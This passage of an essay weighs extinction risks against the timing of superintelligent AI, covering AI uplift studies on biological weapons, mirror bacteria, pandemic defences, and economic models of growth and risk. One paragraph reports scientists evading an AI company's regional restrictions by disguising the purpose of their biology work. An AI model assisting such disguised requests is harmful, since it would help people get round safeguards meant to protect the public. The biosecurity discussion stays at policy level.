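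Made-to-order DNA cost roughly ten dollars a letter around 2000 and costs less than ten cents now, and many students learn techniques that only a few specialists knew a generation ago. These changes matter because the groups that wanted to kill indiscriminately have so far lacked the skill, while the states that had the skill have held back. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, then attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on its biological weapons program in the 1980s but never used the weapons.

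Falling costs have also helped defenders, who mostly need to read DNA rather than write it. Reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a much steeper fall than in the price of writing DNA.

The effect on when to deploy AI depends on whose estimate of the risk one uses. In the earlier example, with a background rate of 0.1 percent a year and a k of 0.1, halving the risk from engineered pathogens would delay the best deployment date by about 22 months using Ord's estimate, eight months using the specialists' and two days using the superforecasters'.

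### Whether AI helps attackers

AI could raise the risk by giving many more people the abilities of a trained biologist. Researchers test this with uplift studies, which compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

The largest laboratory trial of AI assistance found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks resembling those needed to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people given access to the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task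 about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

AI helped far more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't using their full abilities. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading AI agents match or exceed experts on longer tasks that combine biology and programming.

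One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which people can't get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that this was only part of the reason. They reexamined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task and found that only 29 people with AI had started with a plan that could work, not 56 as the original analysis suggested. Twelve of them succeeded in the laboratory, so the success rate of those with a sound plan was 41 percent instead of 21. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

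The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence about current models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some training may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote a plan for a difficult virology procedure, and graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make it fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete plan. In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological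 catastrophe, and graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the AI and likely to succeed.

Anthropic reported similar results for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The median biology expert gave it 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time, and none rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. The company concluded that the model can't replace the few specialists needed to develop new weapons. It was less sure about known weapons, so as a precaution it treated the model as able to help people with basic technical training make them. Anthropic, which was judging its own product, called the catastrophic risk that remains with its safeguards in place "low, but still not negligible".

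Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers real-world misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases involved biological research, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists involved had got around the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned the accounts but was unsure what the scientists intended, so the cases are better evidence that people can evade safeguards than that anyone was preparing an attack.

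By the earlier rule, λ includes attacks that people carry out with AI tools while superintelligence is delayed. Even a freeze on all AI development would not remove this risk, because nobody can recall the models people have already downloaded. Without a freeze, the risk could grow quickly. Suppose the number of people able to carry out an attack doubles every five years. After 20 years there would be 16 times as many, and this part of λ would be 16 times higher if nothing else changed. AI tools for defence would also improve during those years, and λ should include their effect too.

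### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, but scientists might one day build it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create bacteria made of mirror-image molecules (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They argued that such bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Viruses that attack bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. The bacteria could then spread through the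 environment and keep reinfecting their hosts. The scientists couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans.

The evidence is indirect because no mirror organism exists. In experiments, mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies, but nobody knows how an immune system would cope with a whole mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis uncertain, and they don't predict extinction. Still, their warning is somewhat more credible because most of them began as sceptics and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

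In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, a mirror bacterium that behaved as feared would have a high chance of becoming a global catastrophe (g), and no one could do much to lower that chance after a release. Adamala and colleagues expect antibiotics and resistant crops to prevent only a fraction of the harm, since nobody could deploy them across every forest and ocean. The remaining option is to prevent anyone from creating the first mirror bacterium (c). *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

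A constant λ describes this danger particularly badly. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. If they are right, mirror bacteria would add nothing to the risk of a five-year delay, but a 39-year delay would cover the whole period in which someone might first create them.

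Scientists have largely supported the warning. According to the Institut Pasteur, nearly a hundred experts met in Paris in June 2025, and the scientists and ethicists among them concluded that mirror organisms should not be created. The National Academies (2026) published the proceedings of a workshop on the risks and benefits. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the people who wrote the warning don't believe anyone is actively trying to make mirror bacteria, although Kalra, Crawford and colleagues note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell.

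There are still no binding rules on mirror organisms. An article in Think Global Health argues that self-restraint is not enough, because once the technology exists it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined attacker. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to agree on limits, ECOticias reports. Limits are hard to set partly because mirror molecules, as opposed to mirror organisms, may make useful drugs. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, describes prevention as harder than one might think, even though almost everyone agrees on the aim.

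### Screening, surveillance and vaccines

Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening lowers the chance of an attack, especially by amateurs. It does little against governments, which can make their own DNA.

The screening software works fairly well. Microsoft researchers and their collaborators reported in *Science* in 2025 that toxins redesigned with AI could evade it, but that an updated version caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Suppliers that screen badly or not at all are a bigger problem. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed test orders in 2023 for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. A 2024 American policy would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen, but the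 president ordered it revised in May 2025. In September 2026 Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in the country's defences.

If an attack starts, metagenomic surveillance could reveal it sooner. Laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, instead of testing for particular germs, so they can find a pathogen that nobody was looking for. In January 2020 Chinese scientists used this method to read the genome of the Covid virus from one patient's lung fluid.

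If infections double every three days, a system that raises the alarm when one person in 1,000 has been infected gives ten days more warning than one that needs one person in 100. For a disease without early symptoms, the gain could be years. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Detecting mirror bacteria would require new methods, which Adamala and colleagues want researchers to develop. However, most sewage programmes still test only for known germs, and early warning helps only if people act on it.

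Vaccines have saved more lives than anything else on this list. A study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* estimated that Covid vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in their first year. The vaccines arrived 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that time to 100 days, and modellers have estimated that a Covid vaccine delivered that quickly would have saved another 8.3 million people.

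Even a vaccine ready in 100 days may come too late in the worst cases. If infections doubled every three days, a single case could grow to more than the world's population in that time. Real epidemics slow down long before that, but an attacker could release several pathogens at once, and each would need its own vaccine. Faster vaccines would probably save many lives but do much less to prevent extinction. Progress has also been uneven. In August 2025 the American government cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that researchers can design fastest.

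### Clean air, respirators and refuges

Physical barriers can work even when the pathogen is unknown. Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin or eyes, so lamps can run while people are in the room. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, five lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98 percent. The high-efficiency air filters that hospitals use remove at least 99.97 percent of test particles from the air that passes through them.

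It is less clear how many infections this prevents. A trial of older ultraviolet devices in Australian nursing homes found that they reduced respiratory infections by at most about a tenth, perhaps because residents were also infected in untreated rooms. The lamps and filters would have to cover most places where people meet, and very few buildings have far-ultraviolet lamps. A 2023 American engineering standard specifies how much clean air a building needs to limit infection, but compliance is voluntary.

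Respirators protect people wherever they go. A reusable rubber half-mask can have filters as good as a hospital's, but air leaks around the edges, so American workplace rules assume it reduces exposure only tenfold. Powered hoods protect much better. If the people who run power stations, water systems and farms had good respirators, they could keep working through a pandemic with no vaccine, and many others could stay at home. Respirators could therefore help prevent extinction.

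Reusable masks are also cheap. Buying them for 50 million essential workers at $40 each would cost $2 billion. The American national stockpile held about 12 million usable disposable respirators when Covid arrived, while officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion.

Refuges are the most direct protection against extinction, because they only have to keep a small group alive. In 1918 American Samoa closed its harbour to keep out influenza and recorded no deaths from it. Western Samoa, some 100 kilometres away, let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. But a pathogen that spreads for months without symptoms would reach an island before anyone knew to close its borders. The safest refuge would therefore always have some people inside who had been quarantined for longer than any plausible incubation period.

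The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that purpose-built refuges would help in relatively few scenarios, since submarine crews, isolated peoples and government bunkers already provide some of the same protection. His argument is weaker for engineered pathogens than for most disasters, because nobody selected these groups for strict quarantine or for the ability to rebuild. A refuge that saved a few thousand people would barely reduce a pandemic's death toll, but it could substantially lower the chance of extinction (e).

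### Whether defence wins in the long run

Attackers choose the pathogen, time and place, while defenders have to prepare for everything. Attackers also need to succeed only once, and their number will grow as the necessary skills spread. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers the possibility that some future technology will make mass destruction so easy that ordinary policing can't prevent it, and biotechnology is one of his main candidates.

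The biologist Kevin Esvelt is more hopeful about defence. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he expects many more people to become able to cause a pandemic, but argues that protective equipment, early detection and germicidal light could stop one from spreading. A pathogen that spreads from person to person has to travel through air or water, or by touch. An attacker who redesigns it to evade a vaccine would still find it hard to get it through a good filter.

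Barriers also work well together. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, and one case leads to about 15 others where nobody is immune. If three independent measures each blocked 60 percent of transmission, that number would fall to 15 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.96, which is below one, so the outbreak would die out. None of the measures would have to be nearly perfect, but all of them would have to be in use almost everywhere.

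This argument is strong for diseases that spread between people indoors but much weaker for mirror bacteria. Filters, ultraviolet light and bleach should work on them as well as on ordinary bacteria, so people could protect their buildings, but they couldn't filter the air over all their fields. Survivors would have to grow food in sealed spaces, perhaps permanently. Esvelt also signed the 2024 warning, so he evidently thinks prevention is still necessary even with physical defences.

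AI might help attackers or defenders. In one exercise in Anthropic's September tests, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI expert, used Mythos 5.1 to design defences against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of the three generalist teams from that of the two specialist teams. If AI can replace scarce expertise in defence, it may eventually do so in attack as well. Defenders have the advantage of working openly, with large budgets and legal access to laboratories, but they also have to build and distribute what they design.

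Defences therefore seem able to protect people against most pathogens if they are paid for in advance, but as of 2026 people mostly hadn't done so. Attackers can use cheaper DNA and better AI as soon as they become available, while far-ultraviolet lamps, broad surveillance and respirators for essential workers protect few people until someone buys them in quantity. The biological part of λ is probably rising for now, but it could fall within a few years if governments bought equipment that already exists.

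## Does economic growth lower extinction risk?

Governments may become more willing to buy air filters, respirators and surveillance as they get richer. But economic growth also brings new dangers, such as cheaper tools for making pathogens, so its overall effect on extinction risk isn't obvious. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster growth usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the danger for a while. Their paper grew out of a 2020 draft by Aschenbrenner alone, which used a different model.

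The paper's hazard rate, δ, covers every human-made existential catastrophe, including those caused by AI, but leaves out natural hazards, so it is not the same as λ. The paper's two main arguments still apply to the non-AI part of δ. People who pass through a dangerous stage faster spend less time exposed to it, and richer people will pay more for safety. The paper's numbers don't carry over, because they include AI risk.

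The paper is also about speeding up or slowing down all technology together, whereas a delay to superintelligent AI holds back one technology while the others advance. Such a delay would affect λ in the way Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe only to the extent that it slowed everything else too, for example by leaving people poorer or vaccine research less advanced.

### Passing through dangerous stages faster

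In the simplest version of the model, δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Some inventions raise it and others lower it, but it never reaches zero. The total hazard, X, is the yearly hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

Ȧ is the yearly increase in A, so each unit of progress takes 1/Ȧ years. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X).

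Suppose a dangerous stage has an extinction hazard of 0.2 percent a year and lasts 50 years. It adds 0.1 to the total hazard, so humanity has a 90.5 percent chance of surviving it. If the stage lasts 25 years instead, the chance is 95.1 percent.

In this model, a lasting increase in the speed of progress never raises the total risk of extinction, though it can look like a mistake at the time. If the next stage is more dangerous than the present one, people reach it sooner and the yearly risk goes up, but they also leave it sooner. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) call this the "illusion of risky growth". They add that someone who cares mainly about the near future may still have a reason to slow down.

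Stopping technological progress is the worst option in this model, because the hazard then stays constant, and any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk was perhaps much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of biotechnology again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

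The case for faster progress depends on the hazard eventually falling towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and a temporary burst of progress changes only the date. A permanent increase in speed can sometimes make survival possible. Suppose the hazard is 10 percent per century divided by A, a measure of progress that starts at 1. If A rises by 1 every century, the hazard keeps falling, but so slowly that its total over time grows without limit, and catastrophe remains certain. If A rises with the square of time (1, 4, 9 and so on), the total is 0.1, and humanity has about a 90 percent chance of lasting survival.

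The argument so far gives no reason to expect that the world will become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has raised the risk until now, anyone who speeds it up to make the world safer is relying on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They use their second model to explain why it might.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

In the second model, A is the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction they actually consume, so consumption is C = Ax. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous products. The hazard rate is

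δ = δ̄A^α x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The hazard rises by about α percent when technology advances by 1 percent, and falls by about β percent when people cut x by 1 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so new technology is dangerous unless people respond to it. They also assume that β is greater than α, so people can make themselves safer without becoming poorer. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep their old standard of living and spend the whole gain on safety, they consume half of what they could (x = 1/2), and the hazard is 2 × (1/2)², or half of what it was. If β were not greater than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. Finally, they assume that β is greater than 1, so the first sacrifices of consumption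 reduce the hazard the most.

People might make these sacrifices because an extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer, while the life they could lose gets better. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption, so it falls faster when γ is higher. At γ = 1.5, a person whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar about 35 percent as much as before. In the simulation, a year of life is worth about ten months' consumption in 1949, four years' consumption in 2024 and nearly six years' in 2049. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the resulting change in priorities a "pivot to safety".

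A planner chooses x at every date to maximise people's expected welfare. The planner is fairly impatient and discounts welfare by 2 percent a year, so a century from now it counts for only about 14 percent as much as today. Once some sacrifice is worthwhile, the planner sets the value of the last dollar spent on safety equal to that of the last dollar consumed. This gives

δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv),

where v is the discounted value of the whole future.

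If γ is greater than 1, the top of this fraction shrinks as consumption grows. The bottom doesn't shrink to match, because v rises towards a ceiling. The hazard therefore falls exponentially, and its total over time is finite. If γ is less than 1, the value of the future and C^(1−γ) both grow without limit, and the hazard settles at a constant level. The table shows the long-run results for three values of γ, with the simulation's other values unchanged.

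| γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Settles at 0.1% a year | Zero |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/time | Zero |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% of its value each year | 65% |

The first row shows the constant rate that many timing models assume. A wealthy, well-governed society could choose to accept this rate if its people kept valuing extra consumption highly enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a central estimate of 1.5 from macroeconomics, and their optimism depends on the true value being above 1.

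If risk first rises with economic growth and then falls, it follows an existential risk Kuznets curve. The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, in which countries pollute more as they industrialise and then pay to clean up once they are rich. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad says this process is widely thought to be too slow to prevent irresponsible environmental damage, though it may be enough to prevent the most catastrophic warming.

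### The path of risk in the simulation

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and technology grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year in 2024. It rises for another 25 years or so, peaks at a little under 0.18 percent, and then falls. From 2024 onwards, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering a human-made existential catastrophe.

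These figures illustrate the model and are not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the 0.1 percent to match Stern's assumed rate, and chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see.

In the simulation, the hazard takes about a century after its peak to return to the 2024 level, and more than 90 percent of the remaining total hazard comes after the peak. A century after the peak, people give up about 70 percent of what they could consume, although they still consume twice as much as they did at the peak.

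How fast the risk falls depends on the hazard function. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also try one in which people add independent safeguards, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. With the same growth rate and γ, the hazard eventually falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent. In the main model, the planner unrealistically spends nothing on safety until the risk peaks. Another variant corrects this by assuming that the first sacrifices for safety are extremely effective, so the planner starts making small ones while the risk is still rising.

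To measure the effect of faster growth, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that technology suddenly jumps ten years ahead, an increase of 22 percent. The yearly hazard immediately rises from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. But humanity skips ten years of risk, which would have added 0.011 to the total hazard, so the chance of lasting survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain for ten years of economic growth. A safety measure that permanently lowered the hazard by 2.6 percent would achieve the same. The harm from very slow growth would be much larger than the benefit of a ten-year leap, because survival in this model requires technology to keep growing quickly. With the simulation's values, if technology grew only as the fourth power of time instead of exponentially, the hazard would fall so slowly that catastrophe would be certain.

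### When discoveries themselves are dangerous

So far the model has included only state risk. To include transition risk, such as the danger of an experiment that nobody has done before, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well:

δ = δ̄A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β.

The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how speed affects the danger. When ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. For example, if humanity does ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, it has a 90.4 percent chance of surviving them all, whether they take ten years or a hundred. The economist Charles Jones has used this assumption in models of risky research and of AI, and Gan treats the risk from training stronger AI systems the same way.

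Doing experiments closer together makes them safer if ζ is less than 1 and more dangerous if ζ is greater than 1. In the second case, perhaps nobody has time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and halves the number of years the experiments take, so the total risk doubles.

Spending on safety can change the answer, because faster progress gives the planner a reason to spend more. Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

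ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With the simulation's values of β and γ, this raises the threshold from 1 to 5. But the simulated planner makes no sacrifices until about 2049, so the threshold stays at 1 until then.

The higher threshold also depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases costs the same whether it protects against accidents at one laboratory or ten, but each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula exaggerates the savings from doing risky things at the same time, and they draw no general conclusion about whether speed lowers transition risk.

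Stopping growth altogether is safest only if all the risk comes from discovering new technology (transition risk) and none from technology that already exists (state risk). In a December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite, because faster growth may raise transition risk, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

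For example, suppose that existing weapons add 0.1 percent to extinction risk each year until people complete a set of discoveries that make the weapons harmless. Making the discoveries adds another 4 percent if it takes ten years, 2 percent if it takes twenty and 1 percent if it takes forty. The total risk is about 5 percent for ten years, 4 percent for twenty and 5 percent for forty. A society could therefore lower its risk by speeding up if it would otherwise take forty years, or by slowing down if it would otherwise take ten.

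2PM, a business newsletter, reads the paper as an argument against slowing down and writes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That advice suits the forty-year society in the example but would harm the ten-year one, and nobody knows which the real world resembles.

### Whether money can buy protection

Thorstad thinks Aschenbrenner's argument is one of the best for expecting extinction risk to fall, but doubts that it works. In the 2020 draft, the risk rises as people consume more and falls as they produce more safety. Thorstad objects that this fits climate change, where burning more fuel does more damage, but not the dangers that worry most people who think extinction risk is high. For example, the risk of bioterrorism grows as people learn to synthesise biological material, regardless of how much anyone consumes.

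Thorstad argues that replacing consumption with technology in the draft's formula would not be enough. In the draft, consumption is an output of the economy, while technology is an input used to produce both goods and safety, so a proof about consumption might not hold for technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this criticism doesn't undermine their 2024 model. They are right about the objection as Thorstad stated it, because technology raises the hazard directly in this model. But the same worry applies to the assumption that β is greater than α. That assumption is plausible for products that governments can ban or that people can protect themselves against, but less plausible for knowledge that anyone can use. For example, once instructions for making a pathogen are public, people can't withdraw them by consuming less.

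Spending still helps where effective defences exist, so β may well be high for ordinary pandemics but low for mirror bacteria. The argument that growth lowers risk therefore depends on effective defences as well as people willing to pay for them. Aschenbrenner conceded something similar in an early draft, in which catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly.

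Thorstad also points out that safety technology can itself be dangerous, as asteroid deflection might be. This can't happen in the 2024 model, where giving up consumption for safety always lowers the hazard.

### Who would pay for it

Unlike the planner in the model, who decides for the whole world, real governments decide for their own countries. Safety from extinction is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it regardless of who pays. Thorstad notes that even the largest countries bear only a fraction of the global risk, and each would prefer that others pay.

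If the world consisted of five equal blocs, each paying for its own safety measures and counting only the benefit to its own people, the risk would peak later, according to a rough calculation that keeps the simulation's other values. The peak would come about 80 years after 2024 instead of 25, at roughly 0.5 percent a year, and the chance of lasting survival would drop from 65 percent to about 25 percent.

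Faster growth would still help if each bloc spent too little on safety, because each would spend more as it got richer. Underspending raises the risk but doesn't necessarily make faster growth harmful. If the blocs spent so little that the annual risk never fell, however, catastrophe would eventually be certain, and faster growth could bring it sooner.

Spending today does look far too low by the planner's standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the researchers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion effectively over ten years would lower the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. At the simulation's values, that reduction is worth about a fifth of a year's world consumption, or some $15 trillion. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk in 2020.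 Trammell and Aschenbrenner think total spending on safety is much higher, because Ord's figure leaves out the cost of regulation and spending that also serves other purposes. The 1.85 percent comes from Ord's judgments and includes AI, so the comparison is only as reliable as those judgments. Even if the benefit were a tenth as large, it would exceed the $400 billion cost, and the planner would already be spending the money.

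Rivalry between states may be a harder problem than underspending. In a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman argued that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how much people consume. Growth doesn't remove that fear, and it pays for more weapons. China's nuclear arsenal has grown as the country has become richer. For risks of this kind, x might not fall at all as A rises, and the main reason to expect safety in the model would no longer hold.

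### When safety depends on the date

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves describe a case in which faster technological progress is disastrous, where safety improves with time whatever the level of technology. International institutions might work like this if governments need decades to negotiate treaties and learn to trust them.

In their example, the hazard is A times x, and x falls as 1/(1 + t)^2. Suppose the hazard starts at 10 percent per century and t is measured in centuries. If A grows slowly, as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 0.2 and humanity has an 82 percent chance of lasting survival. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, institutions reduce the hazard too slowly to keep the total finite, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

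Models of AI timing usually treat the safety of AI itself this way, with q falling every calendar year. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), safety research progresses at the same rate as in Gan's scenario, with k at about 1.03 a year. One extra year of research before the dangerous period would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 39 percent, not counting any risk from existing systems during that year.

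One can consistently believe that a general slowdown would raise extinction risk and that a delay to superintelligent AI would lower it, because some protections come from wealth and technology and others from time. Vaccines and air filters depend mostly on wealth and technology, while trust between nuclear powers probably takes time. Growth may therefore do more to lower the pathogen part of λ than the nuclear part.

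### Whether progress brings the end closer

Lower risk is only one possible reason to want faster progress. People's lives have generally improved, so reaching each stage of progress a year sooner seems to make every later year a little better. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows that this argument depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose the quality of life in four successive years would be 1, 2, 3 and 4, after which humanity dies out. If extinction comes on a fixed date, such as the day a large asteroid hits, then advancing progress by a year changes the sequence to 2, 3, 4 and 5, replacing the worst year with a new best one. If humanity instead dies because of something it invents at the end of the sequence, advancing progress also brings extinction forward by a year. People then get only 2, 3 and 4, losing the first year without gaining a better one at the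 end.

Ord takes no view on which is more likely, but offers one way to defend the case for progress. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, speeding up progress is worthwhile on average if there is at least a 10 percent chance that the end date is fixed. Progress might also postpone the end by protecting people from natural hazards, but Ord thinks natural risk is too low for this to matter much.

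Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result belongs to a third case, which Ord mentions in a footnote, where progress brings forward the yearly hazard but not humanity's end. Skipping ten years of a dangerous period avoids the risk of those years, which raises the chance of reaching the safe period. The invention that kills everyone works like transition risk with ζ = 1, because the danger is the same whenever people reach it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula covers both kinds of risk, and Ord calls it promising.

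Both papers are compatible with differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of research. They also stress that their results are no argument against regulating dangerous technology, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. Ord adds that if speeding up everything would be harmful but speeding up some kinds of progress would help, then speeding up only the remaining kinds must be more harmful than speeding up everything, and those kinds may include much of science and economic growth.

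## Will extinction risk fall after a dangerous period?

The existential risk Kuznets curve is one of several arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that extinction risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. If the hypothesis is true, the assumption of a constant λ is badly wrong over the next few centuries, and humanity might become safe without superintelligent AI.

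The name "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined that on many planets intelligent beings discover science and soon invent things that could destroy them. Some set limits soon enough and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the rest die out. In 2011 Parfit wrote that humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit asserts this in his books without arguing for it. Ord defends the view at length in *The Precipice*.

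MacAskill adds that the hypothesis matters only if the present is unusually dangerous. If the risk will be higher later, those times may be more important than ours. If it stays high forever, humanity probably has a short future whatever people do now.

### What a lasting fall would be worth

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad shows how much the case for reducing extinction risk depends on this hypothesis. Suppose the risk is a constant r per century and every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The expected value of the future is then

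v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four centuries at a risk of 20 percent, a little above Ord's estimate with AI included, but nearly a thousand centuries at a risk of 0.1 percent.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The value of the cut is therefore

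fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, which is a great deal but not the astronomical value that many people who worry about extinction have in mind.

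Thorstad tries several assumptions that could raise the value of cutting risk. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, a 10 percent cut is worth half a century at a risk of 20 percent and 50 centuries at 0.2 percent. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries and about 50,000 centuries, respectively. Cutting the risk by 10 percent in every future century, with no growth in value, is worth only five-ninths of a century at a risk of 20 percent. In all these cases, the more pessimistic someone is about the risk, the less a cut is worth.

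The time of perils changes this. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and a much lower r_l in every century after that. A cut in this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous centuries, which is at most fv. The rest is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of safety.

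Take a risk of 20 percent for two centuries and 0.1 percent afterwards. A 10 percent cut raises the chance of surviving this century by 2 percentage points. Humanity also has to survive the next century, which has an 80 percent chance, so the chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points. Safety is worth 999 centuries, and the cut is therefore worth about 16. (The text of Thorstad's preprint gives 160 for this case, but its formula and table give 16.)

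The table shows the value of the same 10 percent cut, in centuries, for other assumptions.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
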